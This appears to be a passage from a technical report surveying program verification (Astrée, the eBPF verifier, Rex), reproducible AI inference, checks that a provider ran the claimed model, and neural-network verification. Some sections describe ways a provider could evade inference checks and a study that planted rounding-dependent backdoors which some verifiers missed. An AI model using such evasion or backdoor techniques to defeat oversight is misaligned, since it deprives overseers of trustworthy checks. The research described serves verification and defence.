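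ARC first tried ordinary circuits that always output 1. This version failed because many random circuits of the usual kinds are constant, so the property isn't surprising. *V* also wouldn't have needed advice, because it could have run the circuit on a few random inputs. In the reversible version, the forbidden outputs can be so rare that random inputs would not reveal them.

If *V* had to reject every circuit without property *P*, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers think is false. This is because recognising *P* is as hard as recognising unsatisfiable circuits. Given an ordinary circuit *C* with *n* inputs, we can build a reversible circuit that takes *x*, *y* and *z*, each *n* bits long, and flips all the bits of *z* unless *C* outputs 1 on *x*. An all-zero *z* stays unchanged exactly when *C*(*x*) = 1, so the new circuit has property *P* if and only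 if *C* never outputs 1, and so is unsatisfiable. (ARC's post mistakenly has "satisfiable" here.) Equivalence is also hard to decide for reversible circuits. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) states the result in its title, and *StoqMA meets distribution testing* (2020) also gives a proof.

*V* is therefore complete but not sound, so it may accept a circuit that lacks property *P*. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. It has about a 37% chance of having *P*. Some of these circuits have *P* with no further explanation, so *V* must accept them on the evidence that the first *n* bits do not change. It will then presumably accept many that lack *P*. For somebody who needs a guarantee, acceptance by *V* is much weaker than a proof.

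The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in the conjecture because trained networks are similarly surprising, in that they make far smaller errors on their training data than random networks do. If this always has an explanation that a computer can use, the explanation might help estimate how often a network will fail in rare cases, even if humans can't understand it. However, the conjecture rests mainly on Gowers's intuition, and ARC thinks that, if true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

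There has been little direct progress on the conjecture, which ARC formulated in 2023. According to the Alignment Forum version of the post, *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers had not worked on it directly for some time. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, a post from March 2025, derives stronger versions of the conjecture from a weak one, but only with an additional assumption, and a commenter questions whether there is any reason to believe that assumption.

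In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC looks for methods that calculate the average from the weights at least as accurately for the same amount of work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's own view of the programme, reports that ARC has such a method for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. The method is accurate on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks are not random, so ARC still needs a way to find their structure and use it in the estimate. The researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

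He also worries about obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of a program's text. He describes it as hiding everything except what the program does, which Barak and colleagues proved impossible for programs in general. But most cryptographers believe a weaker form is possible, which makes it infeasible to tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of the same size that compute the same function. This would hide any structure that only one of them has. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them afterwards could be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record the structure as it forms, which is impossible with only the finished program.

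## What has restricting programs achieved in practice?

Chip designers can check very large circuits partly because they know why each part works. Software engineers have tried to gain a similar advantage by giving up some of the freedom of a general-purpose language. Two well-documented cases are the control software of Airbus aircraft and eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of the Linux operating system.

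### Control software that repeats one short program

Many times a second, a flight-control computer reads its sensors, calculates new commands, sends them out and waits for the next clock tick. Synchronous languages are designed for this kind of program. In Lustre, which French researchers developed in the 1980s, the programmer writes equations instead of instructions. For example, *n* = (previous *n*) + 1, with a starting value of 0, counts the ticks. Equations can use values from earlier ticks, but the compiler rejects any program in which a value depends on itself within the same tick. This lets it order the equations so that each value is calculated before another equation needs it. Each tick runs a limited amount of code in a fixed amount of memory. SCADE, a commercial tool based on Lustre, lets engineers draw the equations as block diagrams and generates C code from them.

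For such a program, engineers ask whether each round of the outer loop finishes before the next tick, which is a worst-case execution time problem, and whether an error can occur in any round. They don't ask whether the program halts, because the outer loop is meant to run forever.

Coding rules can bring some of the same benefit to handwritten code. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed ten for safety-critical software in *The Power of 10* (2006). One requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit on its repetitions, and a checking tool must be able to prove easily that the loop cannot exceed it. Suppose a program searches a chain of records, each containing the address of the next. If an error has made the chain circular, the search may never end. Under Holzmann's rule, the program counts the records and reports an error when it reaches, say, 10,000. For loops meant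 to run forever, the tool should instead be able to prove that they cannot end.

Another of Holzmann's rules forbids recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions. Without recursion, a tool can calculate the most memory a program's function calls will ever need. Both rules exclude some correct programs, but the simpler code allows stronger analysis.

### A million lines without a false alarm

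The tool Astrée analyses C programs of this restricted kind. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003) describes how they designed it to prove that control programs are free of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, producing a number too large for its register, or reading beyond the end of an array. Astrée identifies where these errors might occur from the code itself, so nobody has to write a specification.

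Astrée over-approximates by tracking, among other things, the range of each value. To handle the endless outer loop, it looks for ranges that another iteration cannot enlarge. Suppose a counter starts at 0, rises by one on each iteration and returns to 0 after reaching 100. Its range is 0 to 1 after one iteration and 0 to 2 after two. Astrée can jump to a wider range, such as 0 to 100, and check whether another iteration could take the counter outside it. No iteration can, so the range is correct however many times the loop runs.

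As in the earlier example of *x*·*x* + 1, ranges alone can cause false alarms because they ignore how values are related. Astrée therefore also tracks limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. If *y* always equals *x* + 1, it can prove that dividing by *y* − *x* is safe. Tracking every pair would take too long, because the largest program had about 10,000 variables that kept their values from tick to tick. The analyser instead formed about 2,600 small groups of variables that appear together in the code. Only 400 of these groups improved the result, so later runs could skip the rest.

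That program had 132,000 lines of C. An earlier version of the analyser gave 1,200 false alarms on it, and Blanchet and colleagues reduced these to 11, or to 3 on some versions of the program. The analysis took an hour and 40 minutes on an ordinary PC. To find the causes of false alarms, they had started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error. They could therefore assume that any alarm on it was false, trace its cause, and improve the analyser. This effort was worthwhile because people have to examine every alarm. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that examining the alarms would take several person-years at a false-alarm rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines.

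Further refinement removed the remaining false alarms. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* reports none on two flight-control programs of 70,000 and 380,000 lines, which took 1 hour and 10.5 hours to analyse. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) also reports none on a family of Airbus control programs of up to a million lines. It adds that Astrée accepts many other C programs but cannot analyse most of them precisely and efficiently. Astrée's designers kept adding methods until the alarms on one family of programs disappeared, so the result shows what is possible for that family.

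### Checking programs before they enter the Linux kernel

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and every other program, so an error in it can crash the whole machine. eBPF lets administrators add their own programs to a running Linux kernel, for instance to filter network traffic, measure performance or decide which task the processor runs next. Before the kernel accepts a program, its verifier checks that the program reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use, releases any resources it reserves, and finishes.

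According to *eBPF verifier*, part of the kernel's documentation, the verifier checks a program by simulating it from the first instruction and following both sides of each branch. It records whether each register holds an address or an ordinary number. For a number, it also records the smallest and largest possible values and any bits whose values are known. For example, if a program loads one byte, the value lies between 0 and 255. After multiplication by 14, it lies between 0 and 3,570, and its last bit must be 0 because 14 is even.

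Branches give the verifier more information. Suppose a program reads bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet, counting from zero. The verifier rejects the read if the packet might be too short. But if the program first checks the length and stops when there are fewer than 14 bytes, the verifier records that the packet has at least 14 bytes on the path that continues, and allows the read.

Twenty branches in a row can produce more than a million paths. To avoid following them all, the verifier records states it has already found safe. If it has found the code after an instruction safe for any value from 0 to 100 in a register, it can stop following a path that reaches the same instruction with a value from 10 to 20. This often saves a lot of work, but some programs still have too many different states. The verifier therefore rejects any program, safe or not, that it hasn't finished checking after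 simulating a million instructions.

### Rejecting safe programs and accepting unsafe ones

In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of three popular eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier. In every case the original program was safe. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program to stay within the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, a system for answering database requests inside the kernel, had to divide two programs into seven.

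In 22 cases, developers had to get the compiler to produce code that the verifier would accept. Compilers often replace instructions with faster ones that have the same effect. In one example, the compiler copied an address with an instruction for 32-bit numbers. The verifier then treated the copy as an ordinary number and rejected its use as an address. The C code was correct, and the error message referred only to the compiled instructions. The researchers searched specifically for changes made because of the verifier, so their sample shows why it rejects safe programs but not how often.

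Developers cannot easily predict whether the eBPF verifier will accept a program. Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023) quotes the kernel documentation's statement that the only way to find out is to try loading the program.

The verifier has also accepted programs that it should have rejected. *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, by Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), counts 22 security-related bugs that kernel developers fixed in the verifier in 2021 and 2022. Some of these let programs read or change memory outside their permitted area. Over-approximation is a sound method, but a bug in the verifier's own code can make it miscalculate a range and accept an unsafe program. The risk of such bugs grows as the verifier gets larger, and kernel developers have steadily extended it since 2014 to handle new features.

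### Is kernel verification untenable?

Jia and colleagues argue that even a bug-free verifier would not make the kernel safe. eBPF programs do much of their work by calling helper functions, which are ordinary kernel functions that the verifier doesn't check. Linux 5.18 had 249 of them, and about a third called at least 500 other kernel functions. Kernel developers fixed 18 security-related bugs in helpers over the same two years. The researchers argue that the verifier's restrictions lead to more unchecked code, because they make eBPF less useful and developers add more helpers to compensate.

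They also wrote a program that passed the verifier and ran for 800 seconds, long enough to disrupt the kernel. They calculated that a larger version would run for millions of years. That version would eventually halt, so the guarantee of termination was true but of no practical use, like Meyer and Ritchie's limits on the running time of LOOP programs.

Jia and colleagues built an alternative called Rex. Developers write their programs in a restricted part of Rust, whose compiler already rules out most memory errors. The kernel no longer analyses the program when loading it. Some checks, such as whether an array index is within bounds, happen while the program runs. A timer regularly checks how long the program has been running. If it has run for too long, the kernel lets any helper function finish, then stops the program and releases whatever it had reserved.

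A timer removes the need to prove that a program halts, because it stops any program still running at the time limit. This allows loops of any kind, but a correct program that runs slowly may be stopped and lose its work. Rex also depends on the Rust compiler being correct, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this compiler is larger than the eBPF verifier. They present Rex and eBPF as different compromises that can coexist, which is more moderate than the title of the 2023 paper.

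Other researchers want to keep part of the static check. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2021) proposed moving most of the analysis out of the kernel. A separate tool would find a proof that the program is safe, and the kernel would only check that proof. *Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions*, by Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap, proposes checking the program's use of kernel resources before it runs, and its own memory accesses and termination while it runs.

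The maintainers of eBPF have kept the verifier and relaxed its rules. Alexei Starovoitov, one of them, described the changes to loops in his 2024 slides, *Modernize BPF for the next 10 years*:

| Year | What eBPF programs could do |
|---|---|
| 2014 | No loops; the compiler had to write out every round |
| 2019 | Loops with a limit that the verifier could establish |
| 2021 | A helper function that repeats a piece of code a given number of times |
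| 2023 | Counted loops written directly in the program |
| 2024 | Open-ended loops with a check that can end them during the run |

The Rex paper's statement that eBPF rejects any program containing a backward jump is therefore out of date. Starovoitov describes eBPF as Turing-complete because an eBPF program can interpret other eBPF programs, but in practice the run-time check still limits how long a loop can continue. The verifier still checks memory accesses before a program runs, but for open-ended loops the system now relies on the run-time check to force termination instead of proving it in advance.

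Starovoitov does not mention the 2023 paper in his slides, but he concedes several of its points. He calls static limits on running time "not safe enough" and wants timers that can cancel a program. He also calls the million-instruction limit a "horrible user experience", since a small change to the compiler or verifier can push a working program over it. He proposes improving the verifier, for example by not applying the limit while the analysis is making progress. This work continues, and the programme of bpfconf (2026), a workshop for eBPF's core developers, includes a talk on better handling of loops.

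Rex has moved in the opposite direction, with a new version that moves more of the checks to the compiler. In *Slaying the BPF Verifier*, a talk proposal from Google, Gattani (2026) says that the first version's run-time protection had considerable drawbacks in design and performance, although the 2025 paper had reported no loss of performance. Both sides now combine advance checks with run-time limits, and they mainly disagree about who should do the advance checking.

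### Four conditions for success

Astrée and eBPF benefited, to different degrees, from a short formal property to check, small programs, code written to be analysed, and a fixed environment. A compiled neural network has some of these advantages too.

| | Airbus control software | eBPF programs | Compiled neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short formal property | No run-time errors | Safe use of memory and resources; termination | Available for the execution, rarely for the answer |
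| Small program | No, up to a million lines | Yes | Few kinds of operation, but up to billions of weights or more |
| Code written to be analysed | Partly, through simple generated code | Yes, often after rewriting | The schedule is; the weights are not |
| Fixed environment | Known ranges for the sensors | A defined set of kernel functions, which changes over time | Fixed input size and number ranges, but almost any content |

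The number of branches in a program can matter more than its length. Astrée analyzed a million lines of code, while eBPF's verifier can reach its step limit on a much shorter program with many branches. A network's forward pass without data-dependent branches has only one path, so branching would not cause this problem for a verifier.

Some properties of a network's execution are therefore very easy to prove. Suppose a chip multiplies signed eight-bit numbers and adds the products in a signed 32-bit register. No product exceeds 16,384 in magnitude, and the register can hold numbers up to about 2.1 billion. Dividing the register's limit by the largest product shows that a sum of up to 131,071 products can never overflow, whatever the weights and the input. Astrée gives the same type of guarantee for flight software.

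Astrée and the eBPF verifier check that a program runs without certain errors, but they do not prove that an aircraft will fly well or that a network filter blocks the right traffic. People who worry about an AI system usually worry about its answers, and nobody has a short formal definition of "this image shows a pedestrian" or "this advice is harmful". Researchers can state and sometimes prove narrower properties, for example that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer.

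The environment raises a similar difficulty. Blanchet and colleagues needed little more than the ranges of a few sensor values and a maximum running time. For an image classifier, the corresponding range is 0 to 255 for each pixel. This is enough to rule out overflow, but it allows vast numbers of meaningless images, and nobody can write down exactly which images a camera will produce.

The greatest difference may be in the code itself. When Astrée gave a false alarm, its designers could trace the values back and find why the program was safe, such as that *y* was always one more than *x*. They could then extend the analyser to use reasons of that kind throughout the program. Trained weights may contain similar reasons, but these have yet to be found.

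## Does a fixed schedule make results reproducible and checkable?

An outsider may want to check that a company ran the network it claims to have run, even if nobody understands the network's weights. The simplest check is to run the network again and compare the results. This only works if two correct runs give the same result, and they often don't because of the way computers round numbers.

### The order of additions

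Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. The double-precision format holds about 16 decimal digits. Around 10¹⁶, neighbouring numbers in this format are 2 apart, so the computer cannot store 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it back to 10¹⁶. The order of a calculation therefore affects its result:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

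Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an example with eight numbers: 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives. The true sum is zero, but adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results. The differences are tiny in this example but can be much larger in bfloat16, a common AI format that holds only two or three significant digits.

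A neural network adds up thousands of products at a time. To do this quickly, a GPU may split a sum among several cores. For example, five cores might each add 20 of 100 numbers, after which one of them adds the five subtotals. The result may differ slightly from what a single core would get by adding all 100 in turn.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which cores finish is not the main cause of variation in language models' results, though people often blame it. A language model's forward pass normally contains no sum whose order depends on which core finishes first, and running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

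The main cause is the batch size, which is the number of users' requests a server processes together. When there are many requests, each core can compute its own sums from start to finish, but when there are few, the software splits each sum among several cores that would otherwise be idle. The order of the additions in one user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, with the model set to always choose its top-rated token. This produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the next input, so one small difference can change everything after it.

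The team then switched to batch-invariant routines, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the new routines, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention routine.

General-purpose chips can therefore give reproducible results too, though later work found problems with this method. According to *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needs reproducible results can force a whole batch onto the slower routines and reduce the server's output by 56%. *Vosti* (2026) tested the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models on servers. Both still gave different token scores in some tests that changed, for example, how the software split a long prompt. *CoRun* (2026)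 instead pads the work so the GPU always receives it in the same shape, much as compilers for fixed schedules pad short texts.

### What a fixed schedule adds

A compiled program for Groq's TSP fixes the order and timing of its additions. The same program with the same input should therefore give the same bits on every working chip, however many people are using the system. A mixture of experts may be an exception if it limits how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues point out in *DiFR* (2025) that the experts that process a token can then depend on the other requests in the batch.

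This repeatability applies only to one compiled program. Groq's compiler may divide the work differently for another batch size or number of chips, which can change the order of the additions. Another company's chip may also add in a different order or round differently. In the Groq 3 LPX, GPUs compute the attention, so the output's exact bits also depend on the GPUs' software.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem, because the order of additions doesn't matter if nothing is rounded and no sum overflows. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a language model converted to this arithmetic gave identical scores on ARM and x86-64 processors. The conversion is approximate, so the converted model's scores differ slightly from the original's. In a test with an image model that marks an object in a picture, the scores differed by up to 0.049,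 but both versions marked all 65,536 pixels the same way.

### Checking by running it again

If correct runs always give the same bits, any difference proves that something went wrong. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that runs can be checked this way even without batch-invariant routines. The operator of an NVIDIA GPU records the hardware type, the software and the batch size, and a checker uses this record to reproduce the output exactly. The only condition is that the software avoids sums whose order depends on which core finishes first.

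The checker doesn't have to repeat everything. If a fraction *p* of the outputs is false and the checker recomputes *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false output is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1% of the outputs are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, but if only one output in a million is false, they will almost certainly find none.

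Repeating a long training run takes a lot of computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes how a client with little computing power can settle a dispute about the result. The client gives the same job to two providers and accepts the result if they agree. Suppose they disagree about a job with 8,000 training steps. Each provider sends the client fingerprints of the network's state after every 400 steps, and the client finds the first pair that differ. The providers then repeat only the 400 steps before that point, sending a fingerprint every 20 steps. Finally, they repeat the 20 steps before the first mismatch in that round, sending a fingerprint after each step. This identifies the exact step at which their results diverge, and each provider repeats only about 5% of the work.

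A training step consists of many operations, so the providers next send fingerprints of each operation's inputs and outputs. If they agree on an operation's inputs but not its output, the client recomputes that operation to see who was wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The search requires both providers to follow the same list of operations and honest providers to get the same bits, because otherwise the client could not distinguish cheating from rounding. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote GPU routines that add numbers in a fixed order. In matrix multiplication, they calculate many entries in parallel but add the terms of each entry one after another. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, inference took 58% longer on an A100 GPU and 218% longer on the smaller T4. The routines only support 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, whereas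 large models usually run on many. The method also needs at least one honest provider, because if both return the same false result, the client has no reason to investigate.

### Checks that allow for rounding

When the provider and the checker use different hardware, a bit-for-bit comparison would reject honest work. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead compares some of the numbers inside the network and allows for small differences. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the network's last layer, since rounding affects large numbers least. The checker then runs the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token. It accepts the text if, among other conditions, no more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in scale.

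Runs by an honest provider on different GPUs and software had at most 28 such differences, while runs with a secretly changed prompt had at least 67. The method produced no false positives or false negatives in these tests, or in others with the wrong model or precision. But Ong and colleagues chose their thresholds after analysing the errors in some of the same tests, so the method may be less accurate elsewhere. They also acknowledge that a provider could write the text with a cheaper model and then run it through the right one to obtain the numbers.

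Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens as well. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the provider and the checker agree to use the same random numbers. The checker works out which token it would have chosen at each point, and in honest runs more than 98% of these match the provider's. Where the two differ, the checker measures how far the provider's token was from being chosen.

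In one test, the method had to detect a provider that saves memory by storing each of the model's weights in four bits. After 300 tokens, it had an AUC above 0.999 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) The method typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler memory saving in how the provider stores intermediate results for attention.

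Accuracy fell when the checker had to accept honest results from two types of GPU. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score could reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the provider's choices when both sides used the same hardware and software, but not when the checker had to accept both GPU types. The more variation a checker has to accept from honest providers, the more a dishonest one can change without being detected. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) demonstrates an attack that exploits the tolerance needed for bfloat16; exact comparison has no such tolerance.

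### Proofs of correct execution

A cryptographic proof allows a checker to verify a result without repeating the computation. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how checking can take less work than computing. Suppose somebody claims that *C* is the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Multiplying them in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The checker picks a random list *r* of 1,000 numbers and compares *A*·(*B*·*r*) with *C*·*r*, which takes about three million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. Floating-point rounding could make them differ even if *C* is right, so proof systems generally use exact whole-number arithmetic.

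To prove that a whole program ran correctly, these systems turn it into a list of equations, roughly one for each operation. The provider then produces a short proof that it has values satisfying all of them. A straight-line program suits this method because its equations are the same for every input, so the provider can prepare them once. If the number of times a loop runs depends on the data, the equations have to cover the maximum number of iterations or describe every step of a simulated processor. The advantage depends on the form of the program, so a network with a fixed graph also has it on a GPU.

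In early 2025 Arun and colleagues estimated that a proof takes at least 10,000 times the resources needed to run the program. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (2026) reports proofs that take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. In one example, a model took 1.86 seconds to process a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and generate 16 more. The proof took about a minute and a half and cost 6.4 cents in GPU time.

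Larger models are harder to verify. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a test with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The provider divided the computation into 163 chunks, committed to the values in all of them, and produced proofs for only five. Committing and proving took 21 minutes and checking took 46 seconds, but the computation itself, done in whole-number arithmetic, took 13.5 hours. If the five chunks are a random sample, the checker has only about a 3% chance of catching a provider that falsifies a single chunk.

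*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures the overhead of several such systems to show where it arises, and deliberately does not rank them by speed. The figures above come from different models and hardware, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, the reported overheads have fallen substantially in under two years. A proof that needs 50 times the computation of the answer is still impractical to produce for every chatbot reply, but it may be worthwhile when a lot depends on one result.

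### Has the compiler changed the computation?

A proof or a second run can show that somebody carried out a given list of operations. But a compiler produces this list, and it may have changed the computation by mistake. A compiler may replace *a*·*x* + *b*·*x* with (*a* + *b*)·*x* to save a multiplication. In neural networks, *a*, *b* and *x* are usually tensors (arrays of numbers), and a rewrite rule that is correct for some tensor shapes can be wrong for others.

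*TensorRight* (2025) presents a tool that proves such rules correct for tensors of any size. It reduces the infinitely many possible sizes to a finite number of cases and checks each one. The tool verified most of the complex rules in one part of XLA, a compiler that many companies use for AI models.

Dividing a model among many chips can introduce further errors. If two chips each compute half of a sum, for instance, the program has to add the two halves exactly once. TrainVerify, a tool by Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), checks plans for dividing the training of language models in this way. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), it proves that the divided computation is mathematically equivalent to the original, working in stages and with smaller tensors to keep the problem manageable. Checking whether two circuits are equivalent can be extremely hard in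 general, but it is easier when the two versions share most of their structure, as they do here and in chip design.

Mathematically equivalent expressions can still produce different bits. For example, *a*·*x* + *b*·*x* and (*a* + *b*)·*x* are equal for real numbers, but a computer may round them differently.

### Guarantees that rounding can break

Rounding also matters for tools that prove properties of a network's answers, for example that no small change to an image will alter its classification. These tools usually treat the network as a formula over real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the guarantee can fail when a computer runs the network with rounding.

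In one experiment, researchers added artificial neurons whose output depends on the hardware or software to a network that recognises handwritten digits. One of these neurons computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, where rounding loses the 1. They connected this neuron to a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers. The same network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

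The outputs of other neurons depend on the order of additions. One of the resulting networks was right 98.11% of the time when a GPU processed ten images together, but only 0.11% of the time when the GPU processed them one by one with the same software. All the verifiers detected this backdoor, but they all missed the one based on precision. They also missed one in which a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it. In that order the result is 512. If 2²⁴ is added first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. None of the eight combinations of hardware, software and batch size that Szász and colleagues tried triggered this last backdoor, but a verifier that is supposed to provide a guarantee should still have detected it.

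A fixed schedule would solve part of this problem. Szász and colleagues prove that a simple verifier that tracks the range of each value is sound if it performs the additions in the same order and with the same precision and rounding as the deployed network. The compiler of a statically scheduled chip determines much of this order. The verifier would also need to account for how the chip's matrix circuits add numbers internally and how the chip approximates functions such as exponentials, but the manufacturer may not publish these details. If the compiler later produced a different order, the guarantee would no longer apply.

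Szász and colleagues expect verification to become prohibitively expensive without strong assumptions about the hardware and software. That may be true if the verifier has to find the exact smallest and largest possible results, but a cruder limit is easy to calculate. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the rounding error of a sum of *n* numbers is, in any order, at most about

*n* · *u* · (the sum of their absolute values)

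where *u* is the largest relative error of a single addition, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For the neuron with 512 ones, this gives an error of up to about 1,000. A verifier that allowed for this error would see that the result could be 0 instead of 512, and would refuse to certify the network. The drawback is that it would also reject more harmless networks, because the extra allowance grows from layer to layer. Knowing the order would let it use narrower ranges and certify more of them.

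Apart from these verifiers, all the methods described here check how somebody ran a network, not whether its answers are good. If a network had a backdoor that made it give a harmful answer to a secret password, a second run would reproduce that answer bit for bit, and a cryptographic proof would confirm that it came from the stated network. The batch-invariant routines made Qwen3 give the same birthplace for Feynman 1,000 times, and they would have repeated a wrong birthplace just as reliably.

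## What can be proved about a neural network?

A trained network with a fixed input size is a straight-line program, so a computer could in principle answer any question about a single forward pass by trying every input. Real networks have far too many possible inputs for this, so researchers look for methods that cover many inputs at once. They usually try to prove that the output stays within given bounds for every input in a given region.

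For an image classifier, the region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness level in each colour of each pixel. The bounds might require the score for "truck" to stay above all the other scores. Even for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this region contains about 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits.

### Following ranges through a network

The following function is a very small neural network, with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

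*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose *x* can be any number from −1 to 2, and we want to prove that *f*(*x*) always lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

A verifier can track the range of each value, as Astrée does for aircraft software. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2. Since *x* − 1 lies between −2 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting these ranges puts the difference between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These limits are correct but too wide to prove the property, because the ranges don't show that the same *x* appears twice, as in the earlier example of *x*·*x* + 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods "can make stupid mistakes" for this reason, but says they work well in practice.

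A more precise method encloses each ReLU between two sloping lines instead of two fixed numbers. For every *x* from −1 to 2,

ReLU(*x*) ≤ 2(*x* + 1)/3

ReLU(*x* − 1) ≥ 2(*x* − 1)/3

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels *x* and gives *f*(*x*) ≤ 4/3. For the lower limit, we use the line *x*/3, which lies below ReLU(*x*), and the line (*x* + 1)/3, which lies above ReLU(*x* − 1). Subtracting them gives *f*(*x*) ≥ −1/3. Both limits are within the required bounds, which proves the property.

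Bound propagation carries such ranges or lines through a network layer by layer. The line below a ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1, and a bad choice can loosen the resulting bounds. With a slope of 0 below ReLU(*x* − 1), for example, the upper limit on *f* would be 2 again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, which improves its slopes step by step, much as training improves a network's weights.

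### Splitting into cases

Now suppose we want to prove that *f*(*x*) lies between −0.1 and 1.1. The lines above are too loose for this, but we can work out the exact range by considering three cases:

- If *x* is at most 0, both ReLUs return 0, so *f*(*x*) = 0.
- If *x* is between 0 and 1, the first ReLU returns *x* and the second returns 0, so *f*(*x*) = *x*.
- If *x* is at least 1, *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

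The true range is therefore 0 to 1.

Most of the best verifiers use branch-and-bound, which avoids working through every case. It calculates bounds for the whole region and splits the region only if the bounds are too loose. Here it needs to split only at *x* = 0, not at 1. Below 0, *f* is always 0. From 0 to 2, ReLU(*x*) is *x*, and ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between the lines *x* − 1 and *x*/2. This gives *f*(*x*) ≤ *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 and *f*(*x*) ≥ *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2 ≥ 0.

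If the arithmetic is exact, a verifier of this kind can always reach an answer for a ReLU network. Once it fixes every ReLU as on or off, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods quickly find its largest and smallest values. The difficulty is that *n* ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Some may be impossible, as in *f*, where the second ReLU cannot be on while the first is off. In a network with one input and a single layer of *n* ReLUs, at most *n* + 1 combinations occur, but all 2ⁿ occur if there are *n* inputs and each ReLU depends on a different one.

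ACAS Xu is a well-known set of test networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 ReLUs, but these can be on or off in up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. Verifiers can still handle these networks because many ReLUs receive inputs that are certain to keep the same sign throughout a small region, so the verifier never needs to split them into separate cases.

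The difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. The function *f* can be written in another way:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − *x*))

Simple range tracking now gives the exact answer. The inner ReLU lies between 0 and 2, one minus that value lies between −1 and 1, and the outer ReLU lies between 0 and 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes theorems that guarantee a network suited to range tracking for a wide class of functions, at least approximately, but building it probably takes exponential work. A tool called Relusplitter makes the same property harder to prove by rewriting a network so that its outputs stay the same but fewer ReLUs are certain to be on or off. The competition uses some of these rewritten networks as test cases.

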